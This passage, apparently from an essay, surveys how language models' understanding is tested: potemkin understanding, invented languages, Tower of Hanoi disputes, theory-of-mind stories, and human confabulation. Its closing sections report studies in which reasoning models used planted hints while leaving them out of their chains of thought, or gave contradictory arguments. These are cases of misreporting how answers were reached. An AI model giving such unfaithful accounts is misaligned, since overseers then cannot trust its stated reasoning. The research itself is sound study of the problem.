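Write *F*ₕ for the set of readings that people can have, which here is the first three rows, and *F*ₗ for the set that language models can have. The correct reading is *f\**, and *S* is the keystone. A model with reading *f* has *potemkin understanding* if

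*f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f\**.

The name comes from the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. A model with the reading in the last row passes the exam and then classifies √9 as irrational. This failure can't happen if every reading in *F*ₗ is also in *F*ₕ.

Adding a question about √9 rules out this reading but still doesn't guarantee that correct answers come from the right one. Five yes-or-no questions allow 2^5 = 32 readings. Correct answers about √4 and √6 leave 2^3 = 8, and a correct answer about √9 leaves 4. The exam works for people because the wrong readings among those 8 don't occur in people. Perhaps most of them don't occur in models either, but finding out would take an experiment.

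Mancoridis and colleagues first tested whether a model could correctly define a concept. If it could, they asked it to classify examples, generate one under some constraint, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. For example, the model might have to decide whether two words form a slant rhyme, invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy, or fill in the missing part of a haiku.

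| Task | Failure rate over seven models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 55% (rescaled) | 47%, DeepSeek-R1 | 66%, Qwen2-VL |
| Generate | 40% | 23%, Claude 3.5 | 62%, Qwen2-VL |
| Edit | 40% | 29%, Claude 3.5 | 52%, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL |

The classification error rates are scaled so that guessing counts as 100%. A guesser gets half of these questions wrong, so an error rate of 55% on this scale means the models got about 28% of them wrong.

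One objection is that reciting a definition is weak evidence of understanding. Few teachers would credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula just because she could recite it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a harder test that required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

A more serious objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Many people can say what a Shakespearean sonnet is but couldn't write one in iambic pentameter. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of the examples are convincing, such as GPT-4o offering a word that didn't rhyme and then correctly saying that it didn't. But a few examples can't show how much of the 40% failure rate comes from mistakes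 that people wouldn't make. Measuring that would require giving the same tasks to people who had correctly defined the concepts.

The framework also assumes that a model interprets a concept the same way every time. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then asked, in a separate conversation, whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, so it is hard to say that it had a single interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases but failed 39% of the generating tasks, so it seems to have accepted many of its own bad examples. This looks more like the stable misunderstandings that people have.

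The reasoning model o3-mini also contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases, which suggests that the most peculiar failures were already becoming rarer in 2025. But it did no better than average on another test in the same paper, in which models wrote new questions on a topic they had just answered correctly, answered them, and then marked the answers. In one case Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. On average, the models' marking differed from the expected mark about 31% of the time. Part of the test is odd, though, because models also had to write slightly wrong answers on purpose. A model that accidentally wrote a right answer and then marked it as right would count as failing.

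### Languages that nobody speaks

Besides using tests like those above to find failures that a high score might hide, researchers can look for successes that a shortcut couldn't produce. Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase *stochastic parrot* in 2021 for systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* tests a strong version of the idea that language models work this way. It describes invented languages to models, without any examples, and asks the models to use them. The rules are designed so that the right output is very unlikely as ordinary text.

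In one experiment, models wrote stories from three kinds of prompt. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second also asked for an English story but listed rare pairs of letters. The third described the rare pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs typically made up 0%, 0.2% and 57% of all letter pairs, respectively. If the model merely tended to repeat what was in the prompt, the last two figures should have been similar. It did echo the prompt very slightly, but its instructions for using the letters mattered far more.

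The translation tasks are harder. In one, a verb's ending shows its tense, but the two languages use the same endings differently:

| Tense | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

The ending -qw marks the past in the original language and the future in the target language, so a model that copies it gets the tense wrong. To translate correctly, the model has to identify the tense from the original ending and then choose the new ending for that tense, while following about a dozen other rules, including ones on word order, possession and kinship. All five models got closer to the right translation than random strings did, and the best, Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, was sometimes exactly right.

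The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 characteristic strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. They couldn't search GPT-4o's private training data, but it seems very unlikely to have contained these translations.

An exact translation under fifteen rules is strong evidence against copying or stringing together familiar words, because either would produce it only by an enormous coincidence. A few such successes are enough to refute the claim that models can *never* do more. They don't show that models do so reliably, and the paper doesn't claim that they do, or that they understand as people do. A weaker form of Kambhampati's suspicion of approximate retrieval is also still plausible. The web contains many puzzles about unfamiliar languages, with solutions, and a model could have learned from them how such puzzles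 work. But it would then have retrieved a method that it can apply to new rules, which is a good part of what teachers hope students will learn.

The models did worse on a second translation task, in which the question and the answer had no characters in common, so that "two" had to become "2" and even spaces and full stops changed their roles. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06 and two other models 0. This task has only about two more rules than the first, so the models, most of which are now old, evidently depended a good deal on familiar symbols as well as on the rules.

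### Testing a whole family of problems

Any fixed set of problems covers only a small part of what a concept applies to, so Jiang and Zhai had a computer generate problems from a rule. The rule is that if A is in front of B and B is in front of C, then A is in front of C. It stays the same whatever the length of the line, and whether the relation is "in front of", "left of", "taller than" or something made up.

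Small changes in vocabulary changed accuracy substantially, even though the logic stayed the same. When "in front of" and "behind" became "left of" and "right of", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.2% with the same change. The ranking of the two models would therefore have depended on which pair of words a benchmark used.

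Jiang and Zhai trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on example answers to ordering problems that left out the relations "in front of" and "behind". The model then scored 100% on the relations it had trained on, but only about 55% on "in front of", the same as before training and barely better than chance. Someone who saw only the perfect score might well have concluded that the model understood order.

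Another version of the model learned by trial and error, with rewards for right answers and for giving the same answer when a problem was reworded. It scored 81% on "in front of", which it hadn't practised either, so what a model learns in training can carry over to new words. The two methods used different data and amounts of computing, so this doesn't show that rewards are better in general. Even this model did badly on the longest lines, where rewording a problem often changed its answer.

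The test itself has a shortcut, which Jiang and Zhai point out. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line. Take these three statements:

- Cal is in front of Dan.
- Amy is in front of Bob.
- Bob is in front of Cal.

Suppose a question states that Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Cal and Cal is in front of Dan, then asks whether Amy is in front of Dan. The intended method is to link the three statements. But Amy is at one end of the line, so knowing that she is in front of somebody is enough to place her at the front and answer yes. This shortcut works even with 1,000 people. A right answer therefore doesn't show that a model linked the statements, and questions about people in the middle of the line would test that better. The shortcut also makes models' failures more surprising, because it would have given the right answer.

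A single failure shows that a model doesn't meet Jiang and Zhai's condition for competence, but no number of successes can show that it does, because there are always longer lines and other wordings left to test. This resembles the general problem that no amount of evidence proves a general claim, and it matters little for problems within the tested range. If a model gets 200 out of 200 randomly chosen problems right, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1.5% of problems of that kind, since 0.985^200 is about 0.05.

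The calculation doesn't apply outside that range, because the 200 problems were a random sample only of lines up to a certain length, described in certain words. For example, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on lines of up to 1,024 people, but not on the reworded problems with 2,048 people in the separate set. Expecting the same success on longer lines or with other wording requires a reason to think that whatever produced the right answers will still work there.

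Teachers usually have such a reason with students, because they know roughly how students go wrong. For a model, the reason has to come from somewhere else, such as evidence about how it reaches its answers. Without such a reason, a high score supports only the conclusion that the model can solve problems like those on the test, differing only in the ways the tester varied them.

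## Wrong answers despite understanding: when a test is unfair

A low score can mislead as much as a high one. Psychologists long thought that gibbons were less intelligent than other apes, because they did badly on tasks such as pulling in food with a string. The primatologist Frans de Waal explains in *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016) that gibbons' long, hooked fingers are good for swinging from branches but bad for picking up a string from a flat surface. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height, and the gibbons solved the problems quickly.

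The arithmetic for high scores also works for low ones. Suppose that 100 of 200 test-takers have an ability, and that 90 of the 100 who lack it fail the test. If the instructions are so confusing that 60 of those with the ability fail too, then 150 people fail, and someone who fails has a 40% chance of having the ability. If clearer instructions reduce those 60 failures to 10, then 100 people fail and the chance drops to 10%.

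### The same help for both sides

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Programs that recognise images can make bizarre mistakes, such as calling a school bus an ostrich after someone changes the picture too slightly for people to notice. A change that people can't see can't mislead them, so part of the difference between people and machines may lie in eyesight rather than in how they recognise things.

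Firestone suggests giving the machine human limits, such as blurred vision, or giving people the machine's limits. Where neither is possible, a tester can design different tasks that suit people and machines equally well. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had already tried giving people a machine's limits. They used images that look like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a program had labelled as familiar objects. The program had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from given labels, and guess which one the program had picked, they did much better than chance.

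In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen describes a similar mismatch in tests of grammar. An earlier study used sentences like "The dogs that the girl near the trees feeds are hungry", where "feeds" has to agree with "girl" and "are" with "dogs". People did better than language models on the hardest sentences, but they had received instructions and practice, and the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, much less than the people's training, the models did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

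People can blame any failure on unfair conditions, so that explanation should be tested. Beck and Lampinen each identified an obstacle, removed it and tested again. The change must still leave the test-taker to solve the problem. If Beck had tied the string to the gibbon's wrist, the gibbon could have got the food without understanding the task.

### Morgan's canon and anthropodenial

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that an animal's action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could have produced it. This rule is now called Morgan's canon. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover the trick by accident while pushing his head between the railings, and then slowly get better at it. A visitor who saw only the result might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

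De Waal thinks scientists often make the opposite mistake of refusing to see human-like traits in other animals. He calls this *anthropodenial*. Humans and chimpanzees have a recent common ancestor, so he argues that if they behave alike in similar circumstances, similar mental processes are a simpler explanation than each species having evolved its own.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two versions of this mistake for language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). Testers may overlook an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested, as in the grammar study. Or they may dismiss a model's successful method because people don't use it, which resembles the chauvinism towards Martians that Block wanted to avoid.

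Someone who follows only Morgan's canon can propose a new shortcut to explain each success, so no result would ever count as evidence of understanding. It also isn't always clear which explanation is the lower one. Storing a million answers takes more parameters than storing one rule that produces them, so "it memorised them" may be the more complex explanation. Morgan later allowed the higher explanation when there was independent evidence that the animal had the faculty.

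Someone who worries only about anthropodenial can excuse every failure and treat every success as evidence of understanding. De Waal's argument from common ancestry also doesn't apply to language models. They resemble people because they learned from human text, and this training would make their answers look human whether or not the underlying processes were similar.

### Disks, pegs and a collapse in accuracy

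A 2025 dispute shows how hard these rules are to apply. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that a researcher can make longer without changing their rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one peg to another, using a third peg to help. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may not place a disk on a smaller one.

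Before the largest of *n* disks can move, the other *n* − 1 must all be on the spare peg. They then have to move again, on top of the largest. So if M(*n*) is the smallest number of moves,

M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1.

Since M(1) = 1, the next values are 3, 7, 15 and 31. In general, M(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1, so eight disks need 255 moves.

In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of red and blue checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

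The researchers, who work at Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model with and without a long chain of thought. A program checked every move. The results fell into three ranges:

| Difficulty | What happened |
|---|---|
| Low | Models without the long chain of thought did as well or better, and wrote less |
| Medium | Reasoning models did better |
| High | Accuracy fell to about zero for both |

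On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, cited the results as further evidence that even reasoning models don't reason reliably beyond the kinds of cases they trained on.

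### Long answers and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the Tower of Hanoi test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000, so no model could have passed at that size. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapses long before the limit, and suggests that models stop before they have to. In one replication, a model described the pattern and then wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

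Models may fail some puzzles because they shorten their answers to save space, but that doesn't explain most of the failures Shojaee and colleagues describe. In the revised version of their paper, they reply that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 moves. Shortening an answer wouldn't by itself lead a model to put a large disk on a small one at move 40.

Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, was clearly right. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can cross the river, but the original test included larger groups and gave models zero for failing to get them across. The revised version drops these puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. It says that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs upwards, which understates the problem. Its better defence is that models mostly failed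 with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that small errors add up over a long list of moves. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much this matters. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks. If it had the same chance *p* of getting each move right, then

*p*^255 = 0.182, so *p* ≈ 0.993.

With nine disks and 511 moves, the same *p* gives a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, 25 attempts would usually produce one success or none, and R1's accuracy did collapse at nine disks. So accuracy can collapse suddenly even if the model is no worse at individual moves than it was with fewer disks.

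A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. It would put the first mistake at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues also made R1 choose its most likely token every time, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. This shows that random choices between tokens weren't the main cause, but a model's most likely move can also be wrong.

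Instead of a list of moves, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. A teacher would give a student credit for writing that program even if she made a slip when listing the moves. But the program is in many textbooks, so a model could have memorised it. A better test would change the rules, for example by allowing disks to move only to a neighbouring peg. The shortest solution for *n* disks then has 3^*n* − 1 moves, and the usual program breaks the new rule.

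Khan and colleagues also object that nobody gave people the same test as the models. Most adults who can solve the Tower of Hanoi with real disks would probably make a mistake if they had to dictate 255 moves from memory. Firestone's advice would be to test people without disks, or give the model disks, before comparing the two.

### The puzzles again, with fewer obstacles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, an independent group (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test without the two main obstacles. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, making mostly legal moves but going back and forth without solving the puzzle.

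The river puzzle gave a very different result. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini got as many as 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes only a simple routine, in which two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back for the next. Everyone stays with their own agent throughout, so every crossing is safe, and 197 crossings are enough for 100 pairs. The model had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple routine works. So neither long answers nor large numbers of people are enough on their own to make the model fail.

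This also affects a demonstration by Khan and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle for 20 pairs once it could write and run Python code. The boat held four, so the simple routine would have been enough. The model's results with five pairs and a boat for three are more informative. Without Python, o4-mini sometimes declared this puzzle and other solvable ones impossible. With Python, it solved this puzzle by searching through the possible crossings. It could devise a working method but couldn't carry it out reliably in text.

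Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may be right, but he works for the company that makes those models, and he also said it would be interesting to revisit the results. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nine puzzles and includes newer models than Apple did, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It still argues for limits that depend on complexity. But those models are older than GPT-5.5, so the paper doesn't test Bubeck's claim.

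Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that Apple exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow, which depends on its training. He accepts that newer models have pushed it further, though unevenly. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory found results similar to Apple's, wants systems to apply a procedure reliably whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. That is a sensible demand for a tool, but a slip in a list of 255 moves is rather weak evidence about understanding. Failing to get three pairs across a river is stronger evidence because the solution takes only 11 moves, though many people find that puzzle hard too.

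### When people fail in the same way

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Ishita Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues looked for failures that models and people share. They gave both three kinds of problem: whether one sentence follows from another, whether a syllogism is valid, and Wason's card task. Like people, the models did better when the content was believable. Both were more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was true, and both did better on the card task with a realistic rule, such as that skydivers must have parachutes, than with an arbitrary one. The models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer. However, large models did much better than people on the card task and made different mistakes.

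If a model isn't really reasoning because its logic depends on the subject, then neither are the roughly 90% of people who fail the abstract card task, even when they solve the version about underage drinking. Anyone who draws this conclusion only about models needs to identify some further difference between models and people.

There could be such a difference, because models learn from text by people who make these mistakes, and a model might copy a mistake without having whatever causes it in people. To show this, a researcher would need evidence about how the model reached its answer, since the score is the same either way. People also don't make some of the mistakes that models make, such as GPT-4o's mistake with the rhyme, and these can count against models in particular. A company may also reject a model for a mistake that its own staff make, but it is then judging whether the model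 is reliable enough for the job, not whether it understands.

A model can lose marks on a test for being more logical than people. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one problem, Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and the lawn has not been mowed. Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€? Logically, we can't tell, because Mary didn't say what would happen if he didn't mow it. The expected human answer is "no", because people usually take her to mean *only* if he mows it.

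People also know when not to read "if" this way. When Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", they assume the pizza is there even if he isn't hungry. The models were generally good at the literal logic but poor at inferring what a speaker implies beyond it. Some followed the logical rule perfectly and ignored what Mary implied, while others used a single reading for both kinds of sentence. Models trained to reason did no better than the rest.

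Morosi and colleagues wanted to test whether models reason like humans, so it is fair that they counted the human reading as correct. It would be unfair to use the same score to measure logical ability. Still, a model that misses what Mary implies has missed something about how people use the word "if", and that matters if the model is going to advise Paul. The answer "no" is also ambiguous. It can mean that Paul didn't get the money, or that his getting it doesn't follow from what Mary said. A person who meant the second would have given a strictly logical answer but received credit for a human-like one.

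### The transparent bag

*Theory of mind* is the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief stories. In one such story, a girl finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child is asked what the girl thinks is in it. To answer "chocolate", the child has to separate what the girl believes from what the child knows.

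Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the dispute about whether language models can do this. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief stories, but many of the stories came from published work and could have been in its training text. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the study's purpose write 40 new stories, and GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. To get credit for a story, a model had to answer correctly on it and seven other versions, including some in which the character knew the truth.

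In 2023 Tomer Ullman had changed such stories slightly, as other researchers did with arithmetic problems, by making the bag transparent. The girl can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her, but GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate". A model that has learned to repeat the label will pass the usual stories and fail this one. Ullman concluded that the models probably did not have theory of mind. He argued for a principle close to Morgan's canon, that testers should start out sceptical and give a few telling failures more weight than a high average.

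Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues reached a different conclusion after finding that many of these mistakes disappeared when the story spelled out what the changes implied, such as that a person looking at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. They think the models could represent beliefs but had missed an everyday fact about transparent things. Keller and Eisenmann add that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag.

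How strongly this suggests that the models understand depends on how much of the answer the added sentence gives away. After reading "Anyone can see through the bag", a model must still infer that the girl sees popcorn. "The girl sees that it is popcorn" almost states the answer, and a model could answer correctly by repeating it. Researchers could check for this by adding a friend on the phone who has heard only what the label says. A model that keeps track of beliefs should answer "popcorn" for the girl and "chocolate" for the friend, while one that follows the latest hint should give the same answer for both.

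Children make a similar mistake. William Fabricius and colleagues reported in 2010 that many four- and five-year-olds who pass false-belief stories fail matching ones in which the character knows the truth. Some psychologists took this to mean that the children didn't understand belief. Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy argued in 2017 that the easy question confused the children because an adult who asks something obvious seems to want a less obvious answer. When the researchers made the question less odd, the children did much better. Nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 failed for the same reason, but its failure alone doesn't show that it lacked understanding, just as the children's didn't.

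GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores for recent models on the "strange stories", in which a character says something untrue and the test-taker has to explain why. GPT-5 answered and justified every one correctly, and Claude scored just as well without its chain of thought as with it. But the psychologist Francesca Happé published the original stories in 1994, so the models could easily have been trained on them and on what others wrote about them.

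## How the answer was reached: stated reasons and evidence from inside the model

Asking a student why she gave an answer shows how she reached it only if the reasons she gives are the ones that led her to it. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasons match the process that produced the answer. Researchers worry about the faithfulness of language models' explanations, but psychologists had already found that people's sincere explanations are often unfaithful.

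### People explaining choices they did not make

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a fake consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

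Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation explain their choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing what did. Quality, unlike being on the right, is a plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings.

This also fits a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. All of them said that this hint had helped and the moving cord hadn't.

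*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that the stocking study tests the wrong thing. It distinguishes the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe, from its causes, which they were never in a position to observe. A shopper might report correctly that she compared the four pairs and liked the last one best, without knowing why it seemed better. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it is less reassuring for a teacher who wants to know what a student's answer depended on.

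The stocking study also compares groups. It can't show that any one shopper's explanation was wrong, because some shoppers would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, in some rounds, asked for the reasons. In 3 of the 15 rounds, he secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

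Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of 354 such rounds, and in no more than 26% even when counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. In the other rounds, people explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations were which found these just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said she liked the woman's dark hair. A few revealed the original choice, as when someone shown a solemn woman praised her smile. Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but been afraid to say so.

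*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports similar results from a follow-up with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the switches. The researchers then compared the wording of the explanations by computer and found very few differences between those for real choices and those for switched ones.

This doesn't show that people invent all their explanations. Many participants said something like "nice eyes", which could have been true of both faces, and choosing between strangers' faces may not have involved many reasons. But people can evidently give a normal-sounding reason that they didn't have, so how an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true.

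### What people report accurately

People report what influenced their choices much more accurately when they are aware of the possible influences. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine features such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these weights with the ones that best explained their choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films.

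About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the two averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly, but they were less accurate than the person who made them. So people weren't just working out their reasons from their own behaviour, as an outsider would.

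These results are compatible with the older ones because Morris and colleagues listed every feature that could matter, while Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people wouldn't think of. A student may well be right that she worked out the rates of the two pipes but not know that she tried this method first because she had seen it that morning.

### Why people would believe their own inventions

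Mercier and Sperber explain invented justifications as a way of managing what others think. The psychologist Fiery Cushman accepts that this covers some cases, but people also come to believe what they invent. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking that they had unconsciously chosen a holiday in Greece over one in Thailand, and they then liked Greece more. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, proposes that this habit is usually useful:

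1. Instincts, habits and social norms influence what people do, and they mostly influence it for the better.
2. They don't work through beliefs and desires, so what they "know" isn't available to reasoning.
3. A person who invents a belief that would have made her action sensible, and adopts it, puts some of that information into a form that she can reason with.

His example is an infant who crawls to a high place and pulls back from the edge by instinct, not because she believes heights are dangerous. If she concludes from her behaviour that heights are dangerous, she is right about heights but wrong about why she moved. Dennett would say the instinct had a free-floating rationale, which the infant now represents for herself.

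The holiday experiment shows how this can go wrong, because no instinct or habit lay behind the supposed choice of Greece. Cushman claims only that rationalising helps on average. Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalisation can also lead to better decisions by making beliefs *less* accurate. Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall (2020), two of whom worked on the photograph experiment, think in *Letting rationalizations out of the box* that Cushman neglects the role rationalisation plays between people. Cushman's account is a theory of what rationalisation is for, and the example of the infant illustrates that theory without testing it.

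A method for training language models works in a similar way. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues took problems that a model called GPT-J had got wrong, gave it the right answers and had it write reasoning that led to them. They then trained it on this reasoning as if it had found the answers unaided. This training made the model better at solving problems, even though the reasoning gave a false account of where the answers came from by leaving out that the researchers had supplied them.

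### Hints that go unmentioned

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in 2025 by giving hints, much as Maier had. They asked two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint said that a professor favoured one option, and another hid the answer in what looked like data about the file. If a model switched to the suggested option when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

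Claude's chains of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. They often argued in detail for the option the hint suggested, much as shoppers in one study cited quality to explain their choice among identical pairs of stockings.

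Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that influenced their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same kinds of hint. The share of chains that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, but a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

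The exact figures depend on the method used to judge whether a model acknowledged a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about a professor's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than by chance. So the gap between 40% and 90% probably reflects a real difference between models, but a gap of ten points might not.

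The chain of thought also differs from the explanation users see in the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "metadata", in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured. Such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither text in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never used one in an answer, although 93% of its chains of thought contained at least one.

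The title goes beyond the evidence in suggesting that models hide what they know. A final answer is much shorter than a chain of thought and leaves out most of what is in it. The word "professor" may also appear in the chain of thought only because the model is repeating the question or deciding to ignore the professor. Some of the models might have chosen the same wrong option without the hint. The study does show that asking a model for its reasons and reading its chain of thought can give quite different accounts.

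A model's stated reasons can fail to match how it reached its answer, even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. If a model says "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter, at least one of its arguments probably supports an answer it reached some other way. Reasoning models did this too, though less than other models.

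### Useful, meaningful or faithful

People who argue about chains of thought are often answering different questions. One is whether the text is *useful*, meaning that the model does worse without it. Another is whether it is *meaningful*, meaning that the steps make sense and lead to the answer. A third is whether it is *faithful*, meaning that the model reached the answer in the way the steps describe. A model might write any of the following three things before answering "2 hours" to the problem about two pipes.

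| Text before the answer | Useful? | Meaningful? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third plus a sixth is a half, and the model uses this result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same words, after the model has already settled on 2 hours | No | Yes | No |
| A row of dots, during which the model works out the answer | Yes | No | It describes nothing |

Hardly anyone disputes that intermediate text is useful, but there is disagreement about why it helps. Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that this text always reflects how the model reached its answer, told Quanta Magazine that it works.

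Subbarao Kambhampati's group has tested whether the text has to be meaningful. Ordinary chains of thought are long and hard to check, so the group trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search for the path, and the path itself. The records came from A*, a standard search procedure that keeps a list of places to explore and always continues from the most promising one. A program could therefore check every step the networks wrote. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

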